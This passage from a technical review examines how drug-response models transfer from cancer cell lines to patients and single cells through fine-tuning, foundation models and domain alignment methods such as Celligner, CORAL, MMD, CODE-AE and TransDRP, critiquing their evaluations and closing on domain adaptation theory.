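*PERCEPTION predicts patient response and resistance to treatment using single-cell transcriptomics* (Sinha, Vegesna and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that, for each drug, fits a penalised linear regression to the bulk profiles and measured responses of 318 cell lines. PERCEPTION then uses 169 cell lines with single-cell profiles to choose how many genes the regression should include. This is a very light form of fine-tuning, because it uses the single-cell data only to make that choice, rather than to retrain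 thousands of weights.

PERCEPTION predicts the response of each clone in a patient's tumour. If the patient receives several drugs, it uses the drug with the strongest predicted effect on each clone. The patient's predicted response is that of the most resistant clone, weighted by the clone's share of the tumour.

Sinha and colleagues required a correlation above 0.3 between predicted and measured response in held-out cell lines, and PERCEPTION met this threshold for 44 of 133 approved drugs. Its average correlation for these 44 drugs was 0.39, against 0.22 for models trained only on single-cell data. This comparison is biased towards PERCEPTION because it includes only drugs on which PERCEPTION had done well.

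The results in patients look strong. The average AUROC over three groups of patients was 0.83. It was 0.63 for the same models without the single-cell step and 0.67 for Beyondcell, an earlier single-cell method. But the three groups are very different tests:

- The 28 patients with multiple myeloma also served to choose the rule for combining clones. Sinha and colleagues tried five rules, with AUROCs from 0.55 to 0.83, and kept the best.
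- In the lung cancer group, the AUROC of 0.88 comes from biopsies taken after treatment had begun. It shows that PERCEPTION can detect resistance that has already developed, which is easier than forecasting it.
- The breast cancer group is the cleanest test, because Sinha and colleagues applied the chosen rule unchanged to biopsies from before treatment. The AUROC was 0.78, but with seven responders and seven non-responders its 95% interval runs from about 0.52 to 1.00. The model for the drug, ribociclib, also had a correlation of only 0.26 in cell lines, below the threshold.

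So the evidence that bulk pre-training helps with single-cell data is fairly good in cell lines and thin in patients.

### STaR-DR

In *Sample-Efficient Adaptation of Drug-Response Models to Patient Tumors*, Jimenez Cortes, Lalanda and Vega asked when self-supervised pre-training helps. Their model, STaR-DR, trains in three phases.

1. Two autoencoders learn separately to compress cells and drugs. The cell autoencoder turns gene expression and mutations into 700 numbers, and the drug autoencoder turns a fingerprint and chemical properties into 50.
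2. The two encoders and a small prediction network train together on labelled cell-line responses, classed as sensitive or resistant.
3. The model continues training on a few labelled TCGA patients. This phase mainly changes the cell encoder and leaves the drug encoder fixed, because TCGA has few drugs.

The training data combined CTRP and GDSC, with 373 cell lines, 690 drugs and 28,833 responses. The targets were CCLE, with 633 responses, and TCGA, with 2,485 responses from 714 patients and 32 drugs. The baseline had the same architecture but skipped the first phase and learned its representations and predictions together.

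Jimenez Cortes and colleagues also measured how far apart the datasets are. They reduced every profile to two numbers by principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, and computed the Mahalanobis distance between the datasets' average profiles:

d = √[(μ_a − μ_b)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ_a − μ_b)]

Here μ_a and μ_b are the two averages and Σ describes the spread of the data, so d is roughly a distance in standard deviations.

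| Test | Distance from the training data | Result of pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| New pairs of known drugs and cell lines | Same collection | No advantage |
| New cell lines | Same collection | No advantage; both models did nearly as well as on new pairs |
| New drugs | Same collection | No advantage; both models did much worse |
| CCLE | 0.6 | No advantage |
| TCGA, no labelled patients | 18.8 | Weak predictions from both models |
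| TCGA, some labelled samples | 18.8 | Better at every number of samples tested, and clearly so with 20 |

The result makes sense because nearly 29,000 labelled responses are enough to learn a good representation for cell lines without pre-training. Pre-training matters much more when there are only 20 labelled samples from a very different population. Jimenez Cortes and colleagues conclude that testing only on cell lines can hide its benefit.

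Some of the distance of 18.8 may come from empty mutation columns rather than from biology, because the TCGA data had gene expression but no mutations, and the preprocessing filled missing values with zeros. The measure also describes only the inputs, so it cannot detect concept shift.

The cause of the gain is also unclear. The autoencoders trained on the CTRP and GDSC collection, so they had no tumour profiles to learn from before the third phase. Jimenez Cortes and colleagues credit the pre-trained cell representations, which are more compact and regular than the baseline's, but a compact representation can still be useless for predicting response. Another possible explanation is that an autoencoder has to keep enough information to rebuild the whole profile, whereas a network trained only on responses can discard anything that doesn't help with cell lines, including information that might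 help predict response in patients.

A more serious limit is that the study has only one baseline. It isolates the effect of the first phase very well, because everything else is the same. But without a target-only model, the curves cannot show whether the cell-line data were worth using. A target-only model would probably do badly with 20 samples, which cover at most 20 of the 32 drugs, but it could catch up given several hundred. The study also lacks a baseline based on response rates by drug or cancer type. Without these comparisons, STaR-DR is good evidence that pre-training improves this network when labels are scarce, but weak evidence that the network is the best use of 20 labelled patients.

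### Foundation models on drug response

Foundation models are pre-trained on far more data than STaR-DR's 373 cell lines. Wang and colleagues tested eight single-cell models and two general language models on 326,751 cancer cells from 23 studies. In the pooled test, which mixed the studies and split the cells at random, scFoundation had an average F1 of 0.971 on cell lines. When the test cells came from studies absent from training, most scores were much lower. UCE, the best model overall after fine-tuning, reached 0.549 on targeted drugs. The highest score was 0.858, which scGPT reached on tumour tissue with its weights frozen.

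The pooled scores are weak evidence of how well the models predict drug response. Wang and colleagues labelled every cell from a responsive sample as sensitive and every cell from an unresponsive sample as resistant. A random split puts cells from one sample on both sides, so a model can score well just by recognising the sample. Many of the cross-study scores are also unimpressive, since a model that calls every cell sensitive has an F1 of 0.67 when half the cells are sensitive.

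Pre-training on text alone didn't help much when Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini, a small general-purpose language model from 2024. They gave it the names of each cell's ten most active genes and asked it to classify the cell. Its F1 was 0.48 on cell lines and 0.19 on pancreatic cancer. These scores reflect the limits of the test more than those of language models, because ten gene names are very little information and much stronger models now exist.

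Sada Del Real and colleagues made a more informative comparison on GDSCv1, with 561 cell lines and 238 drugs. DeepCDR, a neural network, takes a cell line's gene expression and a drug's structure as input. A second version replaces the expression data with scFoundation's representation of the cell line. TxGemma, a language model that Google DeepMind fine-tuned on about 7 million examples from drug research, receives only the cell line's name and a short description. SparseGO, the group's own network, has connections that follow known biological pathways. The table gives rank correlations between predicted and measured responses.

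| Model | New cell lines, all drugs pooled | New cell lines, within a drug | New drugs, within a drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| SparseGO | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| DeepCDR | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| DeepCDR with scFoundation | 0.71 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| TxGemma | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.41 |

Adding scFoundation's pre-trained representation to DeepCDR raised the pooled correlation on new cell lines from 0.50 to 0.71. The correlation within a drug, the one that matters for choosing which patients should get it, barely rose, from 0.25 to 0.27, with standard deviations of about 0.1. Without scFoundation, DeepCDR's pooled score varied greatly between test sets, so the pre-trained representation may mainly have made training more stable.

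On new drugs, scFoundation doubled DeepCDR's correlation within a drug, to 0.45. But the cell lines in that test had appeared in training, and Heo's results showed that a model can score well by learning which cell lines are sensitive to most drugs. TxGemma had the second-best pooled score on new cell lines but the lowest correlation within a drug, since a cell line's name and description contain little information about how one lung cancer differs from another.

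SparseGO, which used no pre-training, performed best on new cell lines. However, its developers ran the comparison, and all the data came from one screen, so the results don't show how these models would perform in another laboratory or in patients.

Larger models haven't always been given harder tests. *scLong*, which has a billion parameters, was tested on 107,446 responses from the same 561 cell lines and 238 drugs, with a random 5% held out. This is the easiest of the splits described earlier.

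The type of pre-training data may matter as much as the amount. *CancerGPT* was pre-trained on only one million cells, all of them malignant, and its developers report that it predicted drug response better than cell models pre-trained on far more data. This is plausible because most general collections consist largely of healthy cells, but an independent test across studies is needed to confirm it.

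Pre-trained molecular models have often failed to outperform simple fingerprints. *Benchmarking Pretrained Molecular Embedding Models for Molecular Representation Learning* (Praski, Adamczyk and Czech, 2025) compared 28 of these models on 25 classification datasets. Only one, CheMeleon, did better than a fingerprint that counts substructures, and it had no definite advantage on external datasets. In *Budget-Sensitive Discovery Scoring* (2026), a random forest predicting anti-HIV activity reached an AUROC of 0.854 with fingerprints, compared with 0.806 using frozen representations from the foundation model MolFormer-XL and 0.785 using those from ChemBERTa-2. Both benchmarks cover general chemistry rather than cancer drug response, and fine-tuning might have closed the gap. Still, fingerprints take little compute and belong in any comparison.

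### When pre-training pays

A simple calculation shows why the benefit depends on the number of labelled patients. Suppose a model has to estimate one gene's effect on response. The cell-line estimate is precise, but the true effect in patients differs from it by δ. An estimate from n patients alone is right on average but has a variance of σ²/n. Fine-tuning that starts from the cell-line value and stops early gives a blend of the two. If the patients' estimate has a weight of a in the blend, the expected squared error is

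a²σ²/n + (1 − a)²δ²

and the best weight is a = δ² / (δ² + σ²/n). The table uses δ = 0.2 and σ = 1.

| Labelled patients | Source-only error | Target-only error | Error of the best blend | Reduction against the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.040 | 0.200 | 0.033 | 17% |
| 25 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.020 | 50% |
| 400 | 0.040 | 0.0025 | 0.0024 | 6% |

Fine-tuning helps most at intermediate sample sizes, where neither the source model nor a model trained only on the target patients is clearly better. Five patients provide too little information to improve much on the source model, and with 400 the source model is hardly needed.

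The difference δ between the gene's effect in patients and its effect in cell lines matters just as much. If δ is 1 instead of 0.2, the best blend with 25 patients is only 4% better than ignoring the cell lines. A modeller doesn't know δ, which varies across genes and drugs. A badly chosen blend can do worse than the better of the two estimates it combines, which is negative transfer. Choosing a good blend requires validation patients, who come out of the same small supply. Meta-learning trains a model on many small tasks so that it adapts quickly to a new one, in an attempt to learn in advance how far to adjust.

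Self-supervised pre-training reduces thousands of genes to a shorter representation, so fewer weights have to be estimated from the patient data, but it doesn't estimate any gene's effect on response. This helps if the representation keeps the differences between tumours that affect response. The scFoundation results within single drugs suggest that large general models may not keep enough of them. Including unlabelled tumours from the target population in pre-training, as PAIRWISE does, is an easy precaution, but it doesn't guarantee that the representation will keep those differences.

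The most useful experiment is to plot the error of the fine-tuned, source-only and target-only models against the number of labelled patients. The target-only error starts high and falls as patients are added, and once it meets the fine-tuned error, the cell lines no longer help. For most drugs, TCGA has too few patients to extend the plot that far.

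## Aligning cell lines with patients

Fine-tuning can use only patients with recorded drug responses. Unsupervised domain adaptation can use the expression profiles of thousands of TCGA patients without such records. The modeller trains an encoder that gives cell lines and tumours similar representations, fits a prediction head to the cell lines' measured responses, and applies both to patients. If the alignment works, a patient's representation falls among those of the cell lines used to train the head.

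All these methods assume that a tumour and a cell line with the same representation respond alike to the drug. Unlabelled profiles aren't enough to test that assumption, and the next section covers when it fails.

### Batch correction and Celligner

The simplest approach treats cell lines and tumours as two batches of the same experiment. Within each dataset, the modeller subtracts each gene's mean and divides by its standard deviation. ComBat refines this by pooling information across genes to make the estimates more stable.

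Subtracting each gene's average within each dataset works badly if the two datasets contain different mixes of cancers. Suppose a gene's expression is 10 in blood cancers and 0 in all others, in both cell lines and patients. If blood cancers make up 30% of the cell lines and 10% of the tumours, the gene's average is 3 in the cell lines and 1 in the tumours. Subtracting these averages gives 7 for a blood-cancer cell line and 9 for a patient's blood cancer, although the original values were the same.

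*Global computational alignment of tumor and cell line transcriptional profiles* (Warren, Chen and colleagues, 2021) combined data from 1,249 cell lines and 12,236 tumours, with the tumours drawn from TCGA and two childhood-cancer collections. The cell lines and tumours formed separate groups, even after correction with ComBat. The paper introduces Celligner, a two-step alignment method.

1. Contrastive principal component analysis finds directions in which tumours vary more than cell lines. If C_t and C_c are the covariance matrices of the two datasets, it looks for directions v that make vᵀ(C_t − C_c)v large. Warren and colleagues first cluster each dataset and use only the variation within clusters, so that the mix of cancers doesn't drive the result. They then remove the top four directions from both datasets.
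2. The second step looks for pairs made up of a cell line and a tumour, each among the other's nearest neighbours in the opposite dataset. The differences within these pairs show how to shift the profiles in each region of the data. A sample with no counterpart forms no pair, so nothing forces it to match.

The four directions seem mostly to reflect the immune and other normal cells in tumour samples. They were rich in immune genes, and the second correlated at −0.77 with independent estimates of the share of cancer cells in each sample.

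To test the result, Warren and colleagues assigned each cell line the cancer type of its nearest tumours. The assigned type matched the recorded one for 57% of cell lines, compared with 49% before correction. Chromophobe kidney tumours, which have no cell line in the collection, correctly stayed in a group of their own. Brain and thyroid cell lines still matched tumours poorly, perhaps because growing in a dish had changed them.

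An increase from 49% to 57% is modest, and it concerns cancer type, which a modeller usually knows already. Celligner supplies corrected profiles to which a modeller can fit any predictor, but it doesn't predict drug response.

### Shared subspaces

Another option is to leave the profiles alone and keep only the patterns of gene activity that cell lines and tumours have in common. Mourragui and colleagues did this with PRECISE, published in 2019. It runs an ordinary principal component analysis on each dataset separately, which gives two sets of directions, the rows of P_c for cell lines and P_t for tumours. It then factors the product of the two:

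P_c P_tᵀ = U Σ Vᵀ

The rows of UᵀP_c and VᵀP_t are matched pairs of directions, one from each dataset, in order of similarity. The diagonal entries of Σ are the cosines of the angles between them. A cosine near 1 means that cell lines and tumours vary along almost the same direction. PRECISE drops the pairs with low cosines.

The two directions in a remaining pair still differ a little. With two genes, for example, the cell lines might vary along (1, 0) and the tumours along (0.8, 0.6), which gives a cosine of 0.8. PRECISE considers the directions between these, such as the halfway one at (0.95, 0.32), and keeps the one along which the two datasets have the most similar distributions. Finally, it fits a penalised regression that predicts the cell lines' drug responses from their positions along the chosen directions. Kowald and colleagues note that the source can also be xenografts.

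TRANSACT, from the same group in 2021, replaces the straight directions with curved ones. According to *Cross-domain feature disentanglement for interpretable modeling of tumor microenvironment impact* (Zhai and Liu, 2023), it uses kernel methods to capture both linear and nonlinear processes that cell lines and patients share. A kernel is a function that scores how similar two samples are, and analyzing these scores can reveal nonlinear combinations of genes.

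Both methods first choose directions by how much the samples vary along them, without using drug response data. This step can discard a weak pattern even if it determines the response to one drug.

### Matching means and covariances

A neural network can learn the alignment during training by minimizing the loss L_class + λ L_align, where L_align measures the distance between the cell-line and patient representations. The methods differ mainly in how they measure this distance.

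CORAL compares covariances, meaning how the numbers in the representation vary together:

L_CORAL = ‖C_c − C_t‖² / (4d²)

C_c and C_t are now the covariance matrices of the representations, d is the representation's length, and the double bars stand for the sum of squared entries. DruID, the model in *A multi-task domain-adapted model to predict chemotherapy response from mutations*, uses a CORAL loss to align the outputs of two autoencoders, one for cell lines and one for patients.

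Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, can compare whole distributions. It takes the average similarity between cell lines, adds the average similarity between patients, and subtracts twice the average similarity between a cell line and a patient:

MMD² = mean k(c, c′) + mean k(t, t′) − 2 mean k(c, t)

The usual similarity measure is the Gaussian kernel, k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖²/2σ²), which is 1 for identical samples and falls towards 0 as they move apart. If k is the dot product instead, MMD² is the squared distance between the two averages.

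MMD can detect differences that CORAL misses. For example, in a one-number representation, half the cell lines might be at −1 and half at 1, while three-quarters of the patients are at 0 and the rest are split evenly between −2 and 2. Both groups have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so the CORAL distance is 0. With σ = 1, the three averages in the MMD formula are 0.568, 0.645 and 0.532, which gives an MMD² of 0.15. It would be 0 if the distributions were identical.

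### Adversarial training

Adversarial training replaces the fixed formula with a second network, the domain classifier. Ganin and Lempitsky introduced the form that most drug-response models use in 2015, and DANN, the adversarial method in the Alzheimer's example, is the same idea. The domain classifier Q takes a representation and outputs the probability that it came from a cell line. Its loss is

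L_dom = −mean log Q(E(x)) over cell lines − mean log(1 − Q(E(x))) over patients

Training adjusts Q to make L_dom small. It adjusts the encoder E and the head H to make

L_class − λ L_dom

small, so the encoder moves towards representations that Q cannot tell apart. When Q does no better than a coin toss, the two groups look the same to it.

The two goals conflict, but a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and Q lets a single backward pass train for both. The layer leaves the representation unchanged in the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by −λ in the backward pass.

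We can work out one training step by hand with one cell line, one tumour and two genes. Gene 1, which promotes cell division, has a value of 1 in the cell line and −1 in the tumour. Gene 2 has a value of 1 in both. The representation is h = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the gene values and both weights start at 0.5. The domain classifier is Q = s(2h − 1), where s is the S-shaped logistic function, and the head predicts sensitivity as s(h). The cell line is sensitive, λ is 1 and the learning rate is 0.1.

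1. Forward pass: h is 1 for the cell line and 0 for the tumour. Q gives a probability of 0.73 that the cell line is a cell line and 0.27 that the tumour is one, so it separates them fairly well. The head gives the cell line a 0.73 chance of being sensitive.
2. Domain classifier: gradient descent raises its slope from 2 to 2.03, which makes it slightly better at separating the two.
3. Reversed gradient: the gradient of L_dom is −1.08 for w₁ and 0 for w₂, because gene 2 doesn't distinguish the samples. Ordinary descent would raise w₁ by 0.11. The reversal layer flips the sign, so w₁ falls by 0.11.
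4. Response loss: the cell line's label raises both weights by 0.03. The tumour has no label and contributes nothing here.

After the step, w₁ is 0.42 and w₂ is 0.53, and the gap between the two representations has narrowed from 1 to 0.84. Over many steps, the encoder comes to rely on gene 2. This is desirable if gene 1 reflects only the effects of growing cells in a dish. But if dividing faster also makes patients' tumours more sensitive, the training has removed useful information.

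### CODE-AE

He and Xie (2021) first described CODE-AE, which combines an autoencoder with adversarial training, and published a journal version with two colleagues in 2022. It has become a standard comparison for later methods.

The model gives every sample two representations. An encoder shared by cell lines and tumours produces z_s, and a private encoder, separate for each sample type, produces z_p. The shared representation should capture the biology that cell lines and tumours have in common, and the private one what is specific to growing in a dish or in the body. Three losses train the model to make this separation.

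The first is reconstruction. A single decoder D has to rebuild the expression profile from the two parts together:

L_recon = mean ‖x − D(z_s, z_p)‖²

The second is an orthogonality loss, which discourages the two parts from carrying the same information:

L_diff = ‖Z_sᵀ Z_p‖²

The loss is the sum of one such term for cell lines and one for tumours. Each row of Z_s and Z_p is a sample, and each column is one number in the shared or private representation. With two samples, if a column of Z_s and a column of Z_p are both (1, −1), their dot product is 2 and the loss is 4. If the Z_p column is (1, 1) instead, the dot product and the loss are both 0. All-zero representations would also make the loss 0, so He and Xie normalise each encoder's output to prevent them.

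Neither loss says which part should hold the biology. In a test described below, a version with only these two did badly.

The third loss is adversarial. He and Xie use a critic F, which gives each sample a score instead of a probability. Training raises the critic's scores for cell lines and lowers them for tumours, and adjusts the encoders to raise the tumours' scores:

L_critic = mean F(tumours) − mean F(cell lines) + gradient penalty

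L_gen = −mean F(tumours)

The gradient penalty keeps the critic's slope close to 1, so the critic can't separate the groups just by scaling up its scores. Training alternates between several updates of the critic and one update of the encoders, without a gradient reversal layer.

The critic takes both the private and shared parts of the representation, which is a little odd. If the two groups had exactly the same distribution of both parts, one decoder could not rebuild two different distributions of profiles. Reconstruction and alignment therefore conflict, and the result depends on their weights, all of which He and Xie set to 1.

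The first stage uses 1,305 cell lines and 9,808 TCGA tumours, but no drug data. He and Xie then attach a classifier to the shared encoder and train it on labelled cell lines, one drug at a time, holding out a tenth of the cell lines to decide when to stop training. They use no patient outcomes to train the model or choose its settings.

Their first tests covered four chemotherapy drugs. Patients given gemcitabine or fluorouracil counted as responders if they had a complete or partial response. For cisplatin and temozolomide, responders were patients whose next tumour event came later than the median. The table lists the best method other than CODE-AE's variants, with the p-value for its difference from CODE-AE.

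| Drug | Cell lines, responsive / resistant | Patients, responders / non-responders | Best rival | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemcitabine | 301 / 376 | 37 / 55 | Adversarial domain separation network | 0.011 |
| Fluorouracil | 23 / 644 | 34 / 24 | Variational autoencoder | 0.21 |
| Cisplatin | 291 / 377 | 20 / 20 | Adversarial domain separation network | 0.033 |
| Temozolomide | 19 / 660 | 25 / 24 | CORAL | 0.0006 |

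The adversarial version of CODE-AE had the highest average AUROC for all four drugs. But the p-values compare ten training runs tested on the same patients, so they measure how much the result depends on the training cell lines, not whether it would hold for a new group of patients. An AUROC of 0.70 on the 40 cisplatin patients would have a 95% interval of about 0.54 to 0.86. For fluorouracil, the next-best method was an autoencoder with no alignment.

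The adversarial version also outperformed a version with MMD for every drug. Meng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Cancer Drug Sensitivity Prediction Based on Deep Transfer Learning*, also found that adversarial alignment did better than MMD when they moved a model between the GDSC and CCLE screens. However, He and Xie gave the MMD loss the same fixed weight of 1, and tuning it might have narrowed the difference.

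He and Xie tested the three losses more cleanly on brain tumours, training a classifier of tumour subtype on women and applying it to men. With only the reconstruction and orthogonality losses, the AUROC was 0.603, and adding the adversarial loss raised it to 0.932. When they trained on men and applied the classifier to women, the scores were 0.628 and 0.940, but CORAL did about as well, at 0.944.

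By 2022 the tests on patients covered five drugs, and the CODE-AE team had also tested models for 50 drugs on cells from breast-cancer xenografts. Zhai and Liu calculate an average AUROC of 0.70 on those cells.

Their own experiment suggests why xenograft cells are an easier target than patients. Aligning whole expression profiles of cell lines with those of 20 xenograft cell samples gave an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.58 for TCGA patients. Outcomes for the xenograft cells, like those for the cell lines, come from dose-response curves in a dish, whereas the patients' outcomes come from scans.

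Zhai and Liu also split each tumour's representation into a cancer-cell part and a part for the surrounding tissue, and aligned only the cancer-cell part with the cell lines. This gave 0.74 on the xenograft cells but 0.55 on patients, slightly worse than aligning everything.

### Different outcomes in cell lines and patients

None of these alignment losses addresses the difference between cell-line and patient outcomes. CODE-AE handles it by splitting the cell lines' dose-response values into "responsive" and "resistant", then treating these labels as equivalent to patients' labels.

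AITL, published in 2020, gives each kind of outcome its own head. One encoder serves both kinds of sample. A regression head predicts the cell lines' IC50, a classification head predicts the patients' yes-or-no response, and adversarial training aligns the representations:

L = (error on IC50) + (error on patients' responses) + λ L_align

AITL's classification head learns how the representation relates to tumour shrinkage, so researchers don't have to choose an IC50 threshold that matches RECIST. But AITL needs some labelled patients or xenografts. Kowald and colleagues report that it performed best in its developers' comparison with six other methods. DruID has the same two-headed design, predicting the area under the dose-response curve for cell lines and RECIST categories for patients.

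*scATD* (2025), a single-cell method, argues that MMD and adversarial training make sense only if the labels in the two datasets are closely related, because both carry over the relation between representation and label from the source. IC50 and RECIST labels are not closely related. In a test, training on 24 breast-cancer patients with RECIST labels substantially improved predictions of paclitaxel response in other patients, to an AUROC of 0.81. The argument is sound, but this experiment adds little to it, because 22 of the 24 had responded to docetaxel, a similar drug, and the two non-responders had taken tamoxifen, a quite different one, so the model had almost no examples of resistance to learn from.

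### Aligning within cancer types

A domain classifier isn't given each sample's cancer type, so training an encoder against it can give lung-cancer cell lines and breast tumours the same representation, as long as the overall distributions match. If the proportions of cancer types differ between cell lines and patients, a perfect match forces some of these errors. For example, if blood cancers make up 30% of cell lines and 10% of patients, a perfect match aligns 30% of patients with blood-cancer lines, so at least 20% of all patients are aligned with them despite having another cancer.

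Liu and Li (2025), in *Knowledge-Guided Domain Adaptation Model for Transferring Drug Response Prediction from Cell Lines*, tried to prevent this with TransDRP. It starts with shared and private encoders like CODE-AE's and one classifier for all drugs. The second phase adds ordinary adversarial training and a loss based on prototypes, the average representations of each cancer type. The loss pulls each patient towards the cell-line prototype of the same cancer and away from the patient prototypes of other cancers.

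TransDRP had the best scores on six of the nine drugs in the benchmark that Kuang and colleagues used. The benchmark has 1,186 patient records, with at least 90 for each drug.

*Multi-Level Domain Adaptation and Contrastive Domain Isolation with Bilinear Fusion* (Bai, Lv and colleagues, 2026) used the same data for MACB-DRP, which aligns in three stages.

1. The encoder learns to identify a sample's cancer type while adversarial training aligns cell lines with patients.
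2. A second domain classifier receives the representation together with a prediction of which drug it belongs to, so that the alignment takes account of the drug.
3. For each cell line, a further loss pulls the seven most similar patient samples closer and pushes all the others away.

The table gives average AUROCs over the nine drugs, from each team's own experiments.

| Model | Version | AUROC |
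|---|---|---|
| TransDRP | Complete | 0.665 |
| TransDRP | Without alignment within cancer types | 0.640 |
| TransDRP | Without overall adversarial alignment | 0.594 |
| MACB-DRP | Complete | 0.632 |
| MACB-DRP | Without the cancer-type task | 0.573 |
| MACB-DRP | Without adversarial training in stage 1 | 0.568 |
| MACB-DRP | Without drug-specific alignment | 0.617 |
| MACB-DRP | Without stage 3's pulling and pushing | 0.591 |

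Attention to cancer type raised mean AUROC by 0.026 in TransDRP and 0.059 in MACB-DRP. The 1,186 records cover nine drugs, or about 130 per drug, so the AUROC for a single drug has an interval of roughly 0.09 either way. Averaging over nine drugs narrows that interval, so the larger gain is probably real and the smaller one is uncertain.

In stage 3 of MACB-DRP, removing the pull between similar samples barely changed performance (0.627), while removing the push between dissimilar ones reduced it much more (0.586). This is surprising for a method meant to align cell lines with patients, because it gained mainly from keeping most samples apart.

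Bai and colleagues also ran TransDRP themselves and got 0.619, against 0.632 for their own model. That lead of 0.013 is smaller than the 0.046 gap between the two published scores for TransDRP. The best score in their search over the number of similar samples and the weight of the stage 3 loss is the same as their model's final result. This suggests they chose both settings by comparing scores on the test patients, which may explain part of the lead.

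Separating cancer types also makes it easier for the head to score well just by recognising the type, the shortcut described earlier. Neither team's baselines included response rates by cancer type, so the gain could come partly from this shortcut.

### Source-only baselines and independent re-runs

Comparing an aligned model with a carefully tuned source-only model would show how much of the aligned model's score comes from the alignment. He and Xie came closest to making this comparison. Their baselines included a penalised linear regression on the cell lines' expression profiles and a network with the same design as CODE-AE's but no pre-training. CODE-AE scored higher than both for all four drugs.

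Liu and Li compared TransDRP with four networks that other groups had built for cell lines, using published or default settings. The four networks scored 0.1 to 0.2 below the adaptation methods, but they differ from TransDRP in design as well as in alignment. The fairest source-only model would have been TransDRP with both kinds of alignment switched off, which Liu and Li don't report. Neither Bai and colleagues nor Zhai and Liu included a source-only baseline.

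At least three other groups have run CODE-AE on patients. Liu and Li used it as a baseline, and it scored below TransDRP on at least six of the nine drugs. The other two groups found it no better than guessing. Bai and colleagues got an average AUROC of 0.491 over their nine drugs. The DruID team trained it on mutations instead of gene expression, because hospitals routinely sequence a few hundred cancer genes but seldom measure expression. Its AUROC was below 0.5 over 203 patient-drug pairs covering fluorouracil, cisplatin and paclitaxel. Velodrome, another adaptation method, did equally badly.

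These re-runs aren't quite a fair test of CODE-AE. All three teams were presenting a rival model. CODE-AE's developers had already reported that it works better with expression than with mutations. Bai and colleagues split the cell-line responses at a single standard threshold, whereas He and Xie had chosen a threshold for each drug. He and Xie had also tested only patients who took one drug throughout. Still, a hospital could not yet rely on a method that can drop to chance when another group runs it under different conditions.

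### Single cells

Predicting drug response in individual cells raises a similar problem, because the large screens measured responses in cell lines with bulk profiles, and nobody has measured the responses of the target cells. Methods such as scDEAL, which uses MMD, and SCAD, which uses adversarial training, align the bulk profiles with the single-cell profiles.

A bulk profile is an average over many cells, which makes alignment harder. If half the cells in a sample have gene A at 10 and gene B at 0, and the other half the reverse, the bulk profile has both genes at 5 and resembles no cell in the sample. *CSGDA* (Yan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses single cells for both the labelled source and the unlabelled target. It scores each cell on eight states, such as DNA repair and lack of oxygen, links cells with similar states in a graph, and aligns the source and target graphs by adversarial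 training. A further loss pushes the predictions for unlabelled cells towards a clear yes or no.

They tested it on five transfers and gave all the methods single cells as the source.

| Transfer | Drug | Source cells | Target cells | scDEAL | SCAD | CSGDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between sequencing machines | PLX4720 | 163 | 6,548 | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Between melanoma cell lines | PLX4720 | 163 | 101 | 0.678 | 0.882 | 0.931 |
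| Blood to tumour | Paclitaxel | 5,183 | 2,851 | 0.681 | 0.911 | 0.924 |
| Blood to tumour | Paclitaxel and atezolizumab | 2,053 | 4,612 | 0.818 | 0.899 | 0.970 |
| Primary tumour to lymph node | Cisplatin | 611 | 429 | 0.692 | 0.849 | 0.966 |

The last three columns are AUROCs. All three methods scored well across the change of machine, since the cells came from the same cell line. Removing domain adaptation lowered CSGDA's AUROC on the combination treatment from 0.970 to 0.863, so alignment helped there. The comparison with the other methods is less even, because Yan and colleagues chose CSGDA's settings using source validation data but ran the other methods at their default or recommended settings.

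These scores are much higher than any for patients, but the task is easier. The thousands of cells in the blood-to-tumour transfers come from one study, and if the same people gave both blood and tumour samples, a model could score well by matching each person's cells. The blood samples also contain immune cells, which the drug is not meant to kill, so "sensitive" there presumably describes how the patient responded.

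## Why aligned data need not give accurate predictions

Changed test conditions may explain much of CODE-AE's failure when other groups tested it, but alignment also has a theoretical weakness. Two datasets can have identical distributions of representations even when the same representation is associated with response in one and resistance in the other.

### The bound behind alignment

The usual justification for alignment is an upper limit on target error that Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved for yes-or-no predictions. For any model h from a given family,

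ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + D + J

Here ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are the model's error rates on the source and the target. D is a distance between the two sets of inputs. For any two models in the family, one can compare how often they disagree on source samples with how often they disagree on target samples, and D is the largest gap over all pairs:

D = max |P_S(h ≠ h′) − P_T(h ≠ h′)|

The model h* has the smallest sum of source and target errors, and the joint error J is that sum.

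1. On the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or the two disagree. So its target error is at most h*'s target error plus their rate of disagreement there.
2. By the definition of D, they disagree on the target at most D more often than on the source.
3. On the source, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their disagreement there is at most the sum of their source errors.

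The bound is the sum of these terms, so if h has a source error of 0.10, D is 0.05 and J is 0.08, the target error is at most 0.23.

The argument for alignment applies the bound to representations instead of raw profiles. Training on labelled cell lines lowers the source error. Alignment lowers D, because a distance of this kind can be estimated by training a classifier to tell source from target samples, and adversarial training makes the samples harder for such a classifier to separate. If J is also small, the target error must be small.

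The weak premise is that J is small and stays small. Nobody can measure J without patient outcomes, and Ben-David and colleagues warn that source training cannot be expected to work when J is large. When a network learns the representation, J also depends on the encoder. An encoder can merge profiles but cannot add information to them, so the best head on the representations cannot outperform the best model on the original profiles. *Robust Domain Adaptation* (2020) attributes the resulting conflict between D and J to their form, since D is a maximum over models and J is a minimum. A less detailed representation gives pairs of models fewer ways to disagree, which lowers D, but it also gives the best model less information, which raises J.

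The bound shows which quantities matter, but it is too loose to put a useful limit on the error rate. Estimating D from finite samples adds another term to the bound. For a linear model on 999 genes, with 1,305 unlabelled samples from each dataset, that term is about 14, far above the maximum possible error rate of 1.

### Perfect alignment with every patient wrong

An encoder that turns every profile into the same vector aligns any two datasets perfectly, but it makes the source error high, so training would not produce it. In *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) constructed an example in which alignment is perfect and the source error is low, but the target error is still high.

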